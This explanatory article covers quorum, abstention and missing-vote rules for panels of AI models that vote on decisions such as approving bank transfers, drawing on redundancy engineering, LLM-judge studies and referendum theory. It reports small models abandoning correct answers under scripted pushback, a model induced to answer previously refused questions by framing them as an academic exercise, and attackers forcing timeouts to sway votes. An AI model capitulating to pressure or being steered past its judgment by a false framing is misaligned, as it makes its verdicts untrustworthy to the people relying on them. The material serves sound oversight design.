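# Quorum and abstention rules for decisions made by several AI models

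## What is a multi-model decision, and what do quorum and abstention rules do in it?

In a multi-model decision, a software system puts the same question to several AI models and acts on their combined answer. These models form a panel, and n is the number of models in it. A language model can be wrong without showing any sign of it, and the rest of the panel can outvote it. But a panel can also return very few usable answers, or answers that conflict. A quorum rule sets how many usable answers the system needs before it counts votes. An abstention rule sets when the system should adopt no answer, and a default determines what it does then.

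A company might use an AI agent to handle its payments. Before the agent makes a bank transfer, a control program submits the request to five models, each of which must answer "allow" or "refuse". If the panel doesn't reach a decision, the program blocks the transfer.

Several kinds of system work this way, or could. Researchers use panels of model judges to mark other models' work. In *SLMJury* (2026), three small language models each judge whether a solution is correct. Two matching verdicts decide the result, and anything else is recorded as "Undefined". Safety filters can also use voting. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes an entry in which nine voters, all built on language models, label harmful German tweets by plain majority. The closest working example for approving agent actions uses a single model. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a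 computer, gives one guardrail model the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and the model returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe" before anything runs. The bank example puts five models in that position. A fact-checking panel, in which each model labels a claim true or false, would need the same rules.

Merging several models' answers into one text is different from making a multi-model decision, even when the marketing sounds similar. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council on February 5, 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* explains that the user picks three models and a built-in synthesiser compiles their answers into a table of agreements and differences. CIOL adds that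 the synthesiser is a separate model, which resolves conflicts where it can and produces a single answer. Microsoft uses the same name for a mode of its Copilot research agent that keeps the full GPT and Claude reports and adds a summary above them. None of these accounts describes a vote. One model reads the others' answers, and a person reads the result and decides what to conclude. That may suit investment research, but a payment system running unattended needs a decision it can act on without a person reading the answers.

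### From triple redundancy to AI panels

Voting among machines is much older than language models. Engineers who wanted reliable computers from unreliable parts ran three copies of a component and took the majority output, an arrangement that goes by the name of triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, trace the concept to von Neumann and work out what it buys. Suppose each module works with probability R_M, the modules fail independently, and the voting circuit never fails. The trio then gives the right output when all three modules work or when exactly two do:

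R = R_M³ + 3R_M²(1 − R_M) = 3R_M² − 2R_M³

If three modules each work 90% of the time, a majority vote among them works 97.2% of the time. Voting makes the group less reliable than a single module when each module works less than half the time. For example, if each works 40% of the time, the vote works 35.2% of the time.

The model assumes a perfect voting circuit for convenience. In practice, a system can be no more reliable than its voter, according to Florida State University's lecture notes *N-Modular Redundancy*. In an AI panel, the voter is the program that reads and counts the answers, and a bug in it can produce a wrong decision even when five good models answer correctly.

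If two modules' outputs match, both are probably right, though both may have failed in the same way. If the outputs differ, there is no majority, and the engineer knows that something is wrong but not which module is at fault. Sailors had an adage for this: take one chronometer or three, never two. Larger groups can also split evenly. Florida State University gives the example of the Space Shuttle, where an astronaut could disconnect a faulty computer from a group of four. If the faulty computer had kept voting, a matching fault in a second computer would have tied the vote, with two good computers against two bad ones.

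Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis applied the idea to software in 1977 under the name N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other, and a supervising program runs all the versions and compares their outputs. In the simplest case, it adopts the most frequent output. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes the same design for AI, using models with different architectures or training data and a separate software module that collects their outputs and computes the majority. The approach depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 programming problems, treats correlated failure as the limit on what majority voting can gain.

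Lyons and Vanderkulk observe that in hardware voting, binary outputs and an odd number of modules guarantee a majority. AI panels lack this guarantee because a language model can time out, return text that no program can read as an answer, or reply that it does not know. If one of five votes is missing, the remaining four can split two against two. If four are missing, the "majority" is a single model. Quorum and abstention rules exist largely to handle these missing votes.

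### One transfer, six steps

Suppose the company sets its quorum at three responses and its approval threshold at two thirds of the valid responses. A request then passes through six steps.

1. Ask the models. The control program sends all five the same question with the same details: the amount, the payee, the invoice and what the user told the agent to do.
2. Read each response. A valid response is one that the program can read as one of the permitted answers, here "allow" or "refuse", and v is the number of them. A missing vote is a panel member's failure to give a valid response, whatever the cause. Say three models answer "allow", one answers "refuse", and the fifth returns nothing before the time limit. Then v is 4 and there is one missing vote.
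3. Check the quorum. The quorum, q, is the least number of valid responses that the system requires before it counts votes. Four is at least three, so the process continues.
4. Count the votes. There are three for "allow" and one for "refuse". The agreement rate, which is the share of valid responses that give the most common answer, is 75%.
5. Compare with the approval threshold. The threshold, t, is the number or share of votes that an answer needs in order for the system to adopt it. Here 75% exceeds two thirds.
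6. Act, or take the default. The program adopts "allow" and releases the money. If the quorum had failed at step 3, or no answer had reached the threshold at step 5, the program would have taken the fail-safe default: the action that its designers chose in advance as the least harmful one when the system adopts no answer.

The default for the bank transfer is to refuse it. Engineers say such a system fails closed, meaning it blocks the action when it cannot complete a check. A system that fails open lets the action proceed instead.

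If the fifth model had answered "refuse" in time, the count would have been three to two, the agreement rate would have dropped to 60%, and the program would have blocked the transfer. So under these settings, a timeout in the fifth model releases money that a "refuse" from the same model would have held back. This is an awkward property for a payment control, and it arises entirely because the program leaves missing votes out of the total.

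### Declining to answer, and answering "refuse"

The transfer can stop because models voted against it or because the system reached no decision. The two are easy to confuse because the money doesn't move in either case, and the word "refuse" adds to the confusion.

A vote of "refuse" is a substantive answer, meaning that the model has assessed the transfer and judged that it should not happen. If four of the five models vote "refuse", the system adopts that answer, and the record should show a decision against the transfer.

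A model abstention is a single model's "I don't know". In the bank example it is neither of the two permitted answers, so it counts as a missing vote. A stock reply such as "I can't help with financial decisions", which people who work on chatbots would call a refusal, also counts as a missing vote. Counting it as a vote to refuse can make the log misleading, even when the transfer would stop anyway. If four models send the stock reply and the fifth examines the invoice and answers "allow", the log would show a four-to-one decision against a transfer that the only model to consider it had approved.

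Telling these replies apart requires a separate rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open language models respond to stated scoring rules, uses a simple one alongside its model graders. It counts a reply as an abstention if the first sentence contains any of ten phrases, including "not sure", "cannot answer" and "idk". This is workable for trivia, but in the bank example it would misread "I am not sure who this payee is, so refuse", which is a clear vote. The study also counts a reasoning model's reply as an abstention if the model reaches its token limit before it finishes reasoning, so the category combines unfinished replies with admissions of not knowing.

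System abstention means that the system adopts no answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), on medical question answering, writes it as a function that maps each question to ANSWER or ABSTAIN, although the votes there are eight candidate answers sampled from one system rather than answers from different models. A system can abstain even when every model on the panel gives a clear answer, as in the three-to-two split above. It can also answer when one model abstains and the other four agree.

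*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) defines abstention separately for each judge and for the panel. Each of K model judges may answer A, B or "abstain", and the panel has the same three options. The panel adopts A or B only with a strict majority of all K judges, which for K = 5 means three votes. A setting, λ, controls how readily the judges abstain. Raising it can change a judge's A to an abstention but never to a B, and the paper shows that the same is true of the panel's answer. If A has three of the five votes, B has at most two, and raising λ can only remove votes, so B can never reach three.

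### What the quorum tests and what the threshold tests

The quorum is a test of how much of the panel has answered, and the threshold is a test of how far those answers agree. A panel can pass either test and fail the other, as three tallies from the bank example show, with the same settings as before.

| Valid responses | Allow–refuse | Agreement rate | Quorum of 3 | Threshold of two thirds | Result |
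|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3–2 | 60% | met | not met | system abstains, transfer blocked |
| 2 | 2–0 | 100% | not met | would be met | system abstains, transfer blocked |
| 1 | 1–0 | 100% | not met | would be met | system abstains, transfer blocked |

Under a bare-majority threshold, the three-to-two vote would release the money. Even a threshold of 100% of valid responses would not stop the two-to-nothing and one-to-nothing tallies, because all the valid responses in each agree. Some working systems have this gap. The three-judge committee in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), for example, discards failed responses and withholds a score only if all three judges fail, so one judge can settle a question.

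If the threshold is instead a fixed number of votes, it can make a separate quorum unnecessary. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal document understanding, adopts a label only when more than half of all response slots contain it, counting invalid responses in the total. With five slots, a label needs three votes, so two matching votes and three invalid responses produce no decision. Adding a quorum of three valid responses would change nothing, because any label with three votes already meets it.

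The literature does not use these words consistently. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) has a "verdict-quorum gate", which is an approval threshold in the terms used here. The gate aborts when the largest group of matching verdicts is smaller than 2f + 1, where f is the number of faulty agents that the design allows for. With ten agents and f = 2, the group needs five members. If the agents split four, three and three, the system would abort and log "verdict_below_quorum" even though all ten had answered.

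Two measures describe how a pair of settings performs over many questions. Coverage is the share of questions on which the system adopts an answer. Selective error is the share of adopted answers that are wrong. If the control program handles 1,000 requests, adopts an answer on 900 and gets 18 of those wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective error is 2%. The other 100 requests don't count toward selective error, though someone at the company may have to deal with each of them. Raising q or t never increases coverage. It lowers selective error only if the answers it rules out, which had weak or divided votes, were wrong more often than the rest.

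A rule that always names a winner gives up the chance to abstain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a result by Bertalanič in which plurality voting scored up to 32.3 percentage points below a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever one is among the candidates. This worst case shows that the failure happens, but not how common it is. The resulting recommendation is to build abstention into the decision rule, so that the panel declines to choose when support is weak, the vote is unstable, or the leading answer fails an independent check. The check matters because a large number of votes can rest on little evidence. A panel's effective votes are the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as its actual, correlated members. For five models that share the same blind spot about forged invoices, that number may be close to one.

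## Which responses count as valid?

The control program has to sort what the five models return before it can check the quorum. Missing votes all look the same in the tally, but they have different causes, and some of those causes provide information about the transfer.

| What comes back | Example | What it tells the system about the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdict | "Refuse" | The model assessed the transfer and reached a conclusion |
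| Model abstention | "I can't tell whether this invoice is genuine" | The model found the evidence too thin, which is itself a reason for care |
| Refusal to engage | "I can't help with financial decisions" | Little, except that something in the request touched a policy or a filter |
| Malformed or contradictory text | "Allow, although I would refuse it" | Unclear: the model may format badly, or the case may pull both ways |
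| Timeout or service error | No reply within the time limit | Usually nothing, though a long invoice makes a timeout likelier |

A refusal to engage can come from the model or from the company that serves it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges 880 items, each under two differently worded instructions, and classified every response as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. A verdict is a response that the parser, the code that reads replies, can match to a permitted label. A refusal is a response that the provider flags as declined, usually with no content. Any other completed response is malformed output, which they store unchanged instead of assigning it the nearest label. Refusal flags differ between companies. Anthropic's interface gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, OpenAI-compatible services give "content_filter", and Google gives "SAFETY"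 or "RECITATION". A program that checks for only one company's flags will report a refusal rate of zero for providers that use different ones.

This definition can also miss refusals written in ordinary prose. The model has completed its response, so the reply is counted as malformed unless the provider flags it. A bank that wants to know how often its models decline has to look for these replies separately.

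The categories matter even though all of them leave the vote missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure how often a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings. They count malformed output as disagreement and exclude refusals, because a judge that refused every item would otherwise appear perfectly consistent. Similarly, if the bank treated a refusal to engage as a third permitted answer, five stock refusals would look like a unanimous panel.

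### From text to vote

The simplest parser accepts only the single word "allow" or "refuse". It is very unlikely to misread a vote, but it discards many. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve models compared pairs of answers in seven languages. Only 76.9% of the outputs strictly followed the requested format, while a looser parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts.

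Forgiving parsers usually work through a list of patterns. The one in *SLMJury*, where small models mark solutions "correct" or "incorrect", has six levels and stops at the first that matches:

1. a verdict inside a LaTeX box, the form that the prompt for long answers asks for;
2. a verdict in bold;
3. a labelled verdict, such as "verdict: ..." or "the answer is ...";
4. a reply whose first line or first word is the verdict;
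5. a stock sentence, such as "the solution is ...";
6. failing all of these, the last appearance of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text.

If nothing matches, the verdict is "Undefined". When one level finds several matches, the last one wins, because a model's final statement is assumed to be the one it commits to. This rule applies only within a level. Suppose one of the bank's models replies, "**Allow** would be fine for a known payee. These bank details changed yesterday, so my verdict: refuse." The cascade finds the bold word at level two, records "allow" and never reaches the labelled verdict at level three. Level six is even riskier because a plain keyword search would count "I would not allow this transfer" as approval.

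A stricter rule rejects any reply that contains both labels. It would discard the reply with the bold "allow", which is an improvement, but it would also discard "Refuse. To allow this I would need a second signature", which is clear. For the bank, discarding a clear "refuse" is still a smaller error than counting it as an "allow", because it moves the margin between the two options by one vote instead of two. The rule mostly affects models that explain their answers, because their replies tend to mention both options. Asking each model to put its label alone on the last line, and reading only that line, avoids much of the problem.

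Even a very short parser can make serious errors. Aamir and Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, had one model grade another's trivia answers as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their first run produced 190 CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR grades. It also gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters a perfect score for its first answers, although the researchers had read transcripts in which it was wrong. The parser searched the grader's reply for the string "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so it recorded every failing grade as a pass. They fixed this by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. *SLMJury*'s last level guards against the same error by checking that "in" does not come directly before "correct". The bank's labels could cause it too, because "disallow" contains "allow".

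A parser can also read an answer correctly but record the wrong vote if one prompt reverses the question. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, asked in one prompt whether a response contained factual errors and in others whether it was accurate. "Yes" then meant opposite things, so a judge that answered both kinds of prompt correctly appeared to contradict itself. The bank would have this problem if four models were asked "Should this transfer go ahead?" and the fifth was asked "Should we block this transfer?"

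Sending questions in batches adds another risk, because one missing answer shifts every later label to the wrong item. In a batch of payments, one transfer would receive another's approval. For this reason, when Bellibatlu and colleagues sent items to one system fifty at a time and a batch came back eight answers short, they rejected the whole batch and sent it again.

### How often responses are invalid

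Published rates of invalid responses range from zero to almost 90%, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers prompted the models. *PRIMEAPE* reports valid verdict rates from 62.7% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SLMJury* reports 94% to 100% for its sixteen small judges, with most above 99%, across 64,824 judgments in each setting. These figures slightly overstate how often the models gave valid verdicts, because a parser that falls back on guessing from keywords finds a vote in almost any reply. A high share of readable replies therefore doesn't show that the parser read them correctly.

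A tight length limit can keep a model from ever casting a valid vote, however good its judgment. *SLMJury* tested most judges with a limit of ten tokens, or a few words, but had to leave out three that always reason before answering, because they used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge 1,024 tokens because a tight limit cuts off a judge that starts with a preamble, and the program keeps the fragment as its answer.

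*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows that the share of usable responses can rise greatly between the first attempt and the final result. Fifteen models estimated the probability that statements taken from a prediction market were true, and the prompt asked them to end with a number on its own line. Gemini Flash initially gave no readable probability on 88% of items and Gemini Pro gave none on 66%, because they answered in free-form text. A single follow-up message asking for the required format recovered most of these. Mistral 7B left out the required tag on 46% of items, but retries and fallback rules eventually recovered a number in every case. After all the repairs, 12 of 3,120 queries (0.4%) on the main set of questions still had no answer.

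Gemini models appear at both ends of the range, with no invalid responses in one study and a first-pass failure rate of 66% or more in another. The invalid rate depends on the combination of model, prompt, length limit and parser, so the bank has to measure it on its own requests.

Formatting faults are mostly a weakness of small models, at least in *PRIMEAPE*, but a large and capable model may refuse a whole class of requests that the other models on the panel answer. In *JudgeSense*, malformed output stayed under 1% for most combinations of judge and task, and refusals were almost absent. The exception was a task in which judges picked the more relevant of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of those calls and returned malformed output on another 22.4%, so nearly half produced no verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other 23 judges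 had a refusal rate of 0.0%.

### Why the surviving votes are not a random sample

Responses are more likely to be missing for the transfers that deserve the closest look. These transfers more often involve sensitive subjects that trigger filters, long documents that exceed the token or time limit, and hard questions that draw hedged replies no parser can classify. The bank therefore has fewer votes on them, and the votes it does have are not a fair sample.

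Suppose two models each vote on the same 100 suspicious transfers. The cautious model would vote "refuse" on 80 and "allow" on 20 if it always gave a label. The lenient model always answers in one word, voting "refuse" on 30 and "allow" on 70. If both always gave a label, 110 of the 200 votes, or 55%, would be "refuse".

Now suppose that 60 of the cautious model's replies are invalid. If they are missing at random, about 32 "refuse" votes and 8 "allow" votes remain, so 80% of its valid votes are still against paying. But if all 60 come from cases it would have refused, because those invoices also trigger the provider's filter or lead to long warnings with no label at the end, the model appears evenly split, with 20 votes on each side. Across the two models, 50 of the 140 remaining votes are then against paying, or 36%. The majority has switched from refusing to allowing, although neither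 model's judgments have changed, and the lenient model now supplies 100 of the 140 votes.

The bank sees only the 140. It can still work out how large the error could be by assuming that the missing replies all went one way, and then that they all went the other. This puts the cautious model's share of "refuse" votes between 20% and 80%, a range too wide to be of much use. Bellibatlu and colleagues report worst-case bounds of this kind beside their main figures, and note that the bounds are wide wherever refusals are common.

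Whether the remaining models are the least cautious ones depends on why the others dropped out. In *PRIMEAPE*, the three judges with the most invalid verdicts, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, were also the least accurate, partly because an invalid verdict counts as an error there. Dividing each judge's accuracy by its share of valid verdicts roughly corrects for this, and these three still agree with human raters only about 37% to 43% of the time, against 47% or more for each of the other nine. Losing their votes would probably have improved a panel. The remaining models tend to be the better ones when others drop out because they can't follow a format, but if models drop out because of the content, the tally loses the cautious votes it most needs. The bank can tell which is happening only if it records the two kinds of failure separately.

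The way a program presents a question can also affect whether a model answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change whether a judge answers at all. They measure this with the refusal discordance rate, the share of item pairs in which the judge refused under exactly one of the two wordings. The order of the answers can matter too. In *PRIMEAPE*, LLaMA-3.1-70B gave a valid verdict on 97.9% of comparisons with the two answers in their original order, but it gave valid verdicts in both that order and the reverse on only 70.7%.

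The same bias can affect a panel's weights. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) estimates each judge's reliability from past comparisons with known answers, records parse failures as missing, and counts only the verdicts that the parser could read. If a judge's replies fail to parse on the hard cases, its weight is therefore based on the easy ones. If a bank weighted its models by past accuracy in this way, the cautious model's record would leave out the transfers on which it returned no label. Deliberate failures are a separate problem, because anyone able to trigger them could choose which votes go missing.

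### Asking again

A second attempt fixes many invalid responses, but it can also change the model's answer. After a timeout or a service error, the program can safely resend the identical request because there is no first answer to replace. If a reply reaches a conclusion in the wrong form, the program should keep the reply in the conversation and ask the model to restate its conclusion as one word. Starting again from a blank prompt may lose a "refuse" that was only in the wrong form, because models at their usual settings vary from one run to the next.

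The follow-up message has to ask about form without casting doubt on the content. Aamir and Adil asked two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, trivia questions and then pushed back with one of four scripted objections, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When it was wrong, the objections led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. In a further 8.2% of cases, Llama withdrew a right answer without giving another, which on a panel would turn a valid vote into a model abstention. These models are very small, so the rates probably don't carry over to the ones a bank would use, and the experiment didn't test neutral requests for a format. The results are still a good reason to keep "are you sure?" out of a retry message.

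Repeating a question to a model that has declined to answer is different, because the new prompt can change what the model is being asked. In Douven's study, LLaMA 3.1 8B at first refused politically sensitive questions, which made up 22.6% of items. A short message presenting the task as an academic calibration exercise got it to answer most of them. That message described the study fairly, and no single estimate mattered much. If a bank used the same message with a payment panel, it would be telling the model that a real decision was an exercise, and the model would be voting on a hypothetical payment instead of the real one.

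Repeating the same prompt can produce a vote from a model that usually declines to give one. Suppose a model declines to engage with a certain transfer nine times in ten and otherwise says "allow", with each attempt independent of the last. A program that retries until it gets a readable label will record "allow" within five attempts 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) and within ten attempts 65% of the time. The tally will show the vote but not any earlier refusals.

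A sensible policy for the bank would allow one retry after a technical failure and one request to reformat a reply whose conclusion the parser can't read. It would allow no retry after a model abstains or refuses to engage. If a model keeps declining to assess ordinary invoices, the bank should replace it or rewrite the question for the whole panel, then test the new version before using it for real payments. The retry rule also has to be the same for every model and every provisional tally, because retrying only when the count is going against a payment would bias the result toward approval.

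Extra attempts should not give a model extra votes. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times on every restaurant review and discarded the unusable outputs, so some models had more usable runs than others. They averaged each model's runs before combining the models, so every model had equal weight.

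### What to log

A log that holds only the final tally can't settle any of these questions afterwards. For every call, including each failed attempt, the program should store:

- the exact prompt and the raw reply, even when the reply is empty;
- the outcome category, together with the provider's own stop code;
- the parsing rule that produced the vote, so that a keyword guess doesn't pass for a boxed verdict;
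- the model version that the provider reports, the settings, and the time taken.

The model version is easy to overlook, but a provider can change the model behind a name without notice. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep the reported version on each of their 31,194 call records so that a change is at least visible later. Saving the raw reply makes it possible to fix a parsing bug afterward. Aamir and Adil had saved their transcripts and graded them in a separate step, so they could correct the "INCORRECT" error by regrading. This took minutes, while generating the answers had taken hours.

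They also recommend checking the distribution of outcomes for values that can't be right, such as a count of zero for something known to happen. In the bank's log, that might be a model with no "refuse" votes in a month of payments, or a provider whose refusal rate is zero while the rest of the panel regularly declines the same requests. Breaking the counts down by model and type of transfer would show whether the missing votes cluster on suspicious transfers.

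## How should missing votes be counted?

After the control program has sorted the replies, some places in the tally may still be empty. It can treat them in three ways:

- Valid-only counting drops the missing votes and works with shares of v, the number of valid responses.
- Full-panel counting keeps n as the denominator, so an answer needs the same number of votes however many models reply.
- All-or-nothing counting voids the decision if even one vote is missing.

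The table applies each treatment to the bank's five models. Every rule uses a bare majority to keep the comparison simple. Valid-only counting requires more than half of v, with a quorum of three, and the other two treatments require three votes out of five.

| Allow–refuse–missing | Valid-only, quorum of 3 | Full-panel, 3 of 5 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2–0 | allow | allow | allow |
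| 3–1–1 | allow | allow | no decision |
| 2–2–1 | no decision (tie) | no decision | no decision |
| 2–1–2 | allow | no decision | no decision |
| 2–0–3 | no decision | no decision | no decision |

"No decision" means that the system abstains, so the program blocks the transfer by default. Five models can produce 21 different tallies. Valid-only counting releases the money on seven of them, full-panel counting on six and all-or-nothing counting on three. Valid-only and full-panel counting give different results on only one tally, 2–1–2 (two votes to release, one to block and two missing), which causes most of the problems described below.

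A fixed threshold of three allow votes also acts as a quorum, whereas a threshold set as a share of valid responses needs a separate one. The fixed threshold becomes stricter as votes go missing, since three allow votes are 60% of five valid responses, 75% of four and 100% of three. If an outage at one provider takes out two of five models, any one of the remaining three can block a payment.

A rule that still reaches a decision when votes are missing depends on an assumption about how the absent models would have voted. In *The voter who wasn't there*, Corte-Real and Pereira (2002) prove that if people can abstain from a referendum, no voting rule can guarantee a representative result without assumptions about what the abstainers want. They recommend deciding first how to interpret abstention, then deriving the voting rule from that interpretation.

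With valid-only counting, the bank assumes that the missing models would have split the way the others did. That assumption fails when cautious models drop out on suspicious invoices, as in the earlier example where the majority switched from refusing to allowing. With full-panel counting, the bank assumes that a missing model would not have voted "allow". This is often false too, because most timeouts have nothing to do with the invoice, but the resulting error is a blocked payment that somebody can release later. All-or-nothing counting requires no assumption about the missing votes, but it leaves the bank without a decision whenever a vote is missing.

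### The no-show paradox

Suppose two models answer "allow" and three time out. Then v is 2, which is below the quorum of three, so valid-only counting blocks the transfer. If one of the slow models had voted "refuse" in time, its vote would have raised v to 3 and met the quorum, causing the transfer to go through by two votes to one.

Social-choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, call this the no-show paradox, because a voter gets a better result by not voting than by voting for what they want. The six-step example at the start had the opposite problem, where a timeout released money that a "refuse" vote would have held back. A bank that uses valid-only counting can have either problem, depending on how close the tally is to the quorum.

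Raising the threshold removes the paradox only if the new threshold is above (q − 1)/q, where q is the quorum. The worst case is a tally one vote short of the quorum in which every valid vote is "allow". Adding one "refuse" completes the quorum and leaves "allow" with a share of exactly (q − 1)/q. The threshold must therefore be above two thirds for a quorum of three and above three quarters for a quorum of four. The threshold in the six-step example is exactly two thirds, which a two-to-one vote meets, so the paradox still occurs there.

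A fixed threshold avoids the problem. The program releases the money only if at least three models vote "allow", and a "refuse" vote can't increase that count. Moving from 2–0–3 to 2–1–2 still leaves two allows, which is too few.

Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, study how often the paradox arises in a model of large referendums. A vote against a reform can change the result by denying the reform a majority or by completing the quorum, which lets the reform pass. They show that completing the quorum is more likely, even when voters expect turnout to meet the quorum.

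The same comparison is easy to work out for five models. Let each of the other four independently vote "allow" with probability a, vote "refuse" with probability r, or go missing with probability m. Compared with going missing, a "refuse" from the fifth model changes the outcome in two cases:

- It stops the payment when the other four split into two allows, one refusal and one missing vote, because it turns a two-to-one win into a tie. The probability is 12a²rm.
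- It releases the payment when the other four split into two allows and two missing votes. The probability is 6a²m².

Dividing one probability by the other shows that the fifth model's "refuse" backfires more often than it helps whenever m is more than twice r. This is quite plausible for routine payments, because models seldom refuse them and sometimes time out. With a = 94%, r = 1% and m = 5%, the "refuse" would stop a payment about 0.5% of the time, release one about 1.3% of the time, and otherwise make no difference. The calculation treats failures as independent. A shared outage would make two missing votes at once more common, so the "refuse" would backfire more often.

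### Lessons from referendums

Governments have used quorums in referendums for a long time, so the paradox has a literature of its own. Pauly (2013), in *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*, illustrates it with the bank's exact numbers: five voters, a quorum of three, two votes for change, one against and two absences. Change wins, although the opponent could have kept the status quo by staying at home. In the bank's terms, with A allows and R refusals, he compares two rules:

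- Participation quorum: adopt "allow" if A > R and A + R ≥ q.
- Acceptance quorum: adopt "allow" if A > R and A ≥ q.

In both cases, any other tally leaves the status quo in place. With five models and q = 3, the acceptance quorum gives the same payments as full-panel counting.

Pauly proves that acceptance quorums are the only rules that meet all six of these conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and always return one of the two outcomes. It must adopt change only if more people vote for it than against it, and must adopt it if everyone votes for it. If a proposal fails despite having a majority, it must still fail when fewer people vote. Finally, people who want change can never do better than voting for it, and people who oppose change can never do better than voting against it. This last condition is the one that the participation quorum breaks, and it matters most to the bank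 because it means that a "refuse" can never help a payment through.

Adding a separate quorum to a fixed threshold can bring the paradox back. Suppose the bank requires three allows and, for extra safety, four valid responses. A tally of 3–0–2 then blocks the transfer, but 3–1–1 releases it, so the transfer goes through because a model refused instead of failing to respond. Pauly discusses a similar rule, which counts absentees as votes against change but keeps a participation quorum, and finds that an opponent's best choice is to abstain. If the bank wants more caution, it should raise the threshold to four allows instead of adding a quorum.

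The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gives an example in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) in which 48% of electors support a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. If the law requires half the electorate to turn out, the 5% can defeat the proposal by staying at home, whereas voting against it would bring turnout to 53% and let it pass. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) reports that 141 of 1,117 local property-tax measures in Oregon failed because of a 50% turnout requirement. About half of those would have passed if enough extra people had turned out to vote no.

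Opponents of a proposal seem to have learned that they can help defeat it by abstaining when there is a participation quorum. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) found that such a quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points in data on referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007.

Researchers disagree about whether an acceptance quorum, which many of them call an approval quorum, removes the incentive to abstain. Maniquet and Morelli find that it removes all such incentives. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, assume that voting takes some effort, and in their model either kind of quorum can lead supporters of the status quo to abstain on purpose. A laboratory study, *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, found that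 both kinds lowered participation and made boycotts much more likely. Official advice has changed. *Referendums in Europe*, an earlier report on the legal rules, called an approval quorum "considerably preferable" to a participation quorum, but the *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* advises against both and accepts approval quorums only for fundamental constitutional questions.

Most of this dispute is about people deciding whether voting is worth the trouble and parties deciding whether to campaign, so it doesn't apply to a panel of models. The control program requests a vote from all five models every time, and an ordinary model doesn't time out in order to influence the result, though someone who can make models time out might do so for that reason. The arithmetic still applies, because a missing vote has the same effect on the count whether or not it was deliberate. An approval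 quorum can also defeat a reform that most voters support. That is a serious fault in a public vote, but in a payment control that refuses by default, it only means that weak support isn't enough to move money.

### Giving the missing vote to the default

The *Genius Modular Redundancy Flexible Triple Modular Redundant (TMR) System User's Manual* (GE, 1995) describes a similar rule for industrial safety systems with three programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery. Each controller sends a command of 1 (on) or 0 (off) to a group of output blocks. The blocks compare the three commands and set the output to the state that at least two controllers chose.

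If one controller goes offline, the blocks still hold a two-out-of-three vote. They replace the missing command with a preset value called the duplex default, which an engineer chooses when configuring the block.

| Commands from the two working controllers | Output if the duplex default is 0 | Output if the duplex default is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

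With a default of 0, both working controllers must command 1 to switch the output on, whereas with a default of 1, either can do it alone. The default therefore has the same effect as a vote from the missing controller. The safer default depends on the machine, because switching everything off closes a fuel valve but also stops a fire pump.

If the bank counts every missing vote as "refuse" and requires a majority of five, "allow" still needs three real votes, so the program releases the same payments as under full-panel counting. If the bank counts missing votes as "allow", the program releases a payment unless three models vote "refuse", even if all five time out and no model has assessed it.

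The two ways of describing the rule produce different logs. If two models vote "refuse" and three time out, filling in the default for the missing votes would record a unanimous decision against the transfer, although only two models made one. In its fault reports, GE's software logs a discrepancy for a working controller that disagrees with the vote, but not for one that is offline. The bank's program should likewise use the default when it counts the votes but still log the missing votes as missing.

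GE's blocks also ignore commands from a controller that has come back online until all those commands match the current voted outputs or an operator forces the controller back in. According to the manual, a returning controller might otherwise reverse a safety shutdown. The bank has a smaller version of this problem when a slow "allow" arrives after the program has blocked a transfer. The program should log the late vote and leave the transfer blocked. Any new request for the transfer should go to the whole panel.

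The substitution applies when one controller is missing. With two offline, the blocks simply follow the one that remains.

### Voiding the decision

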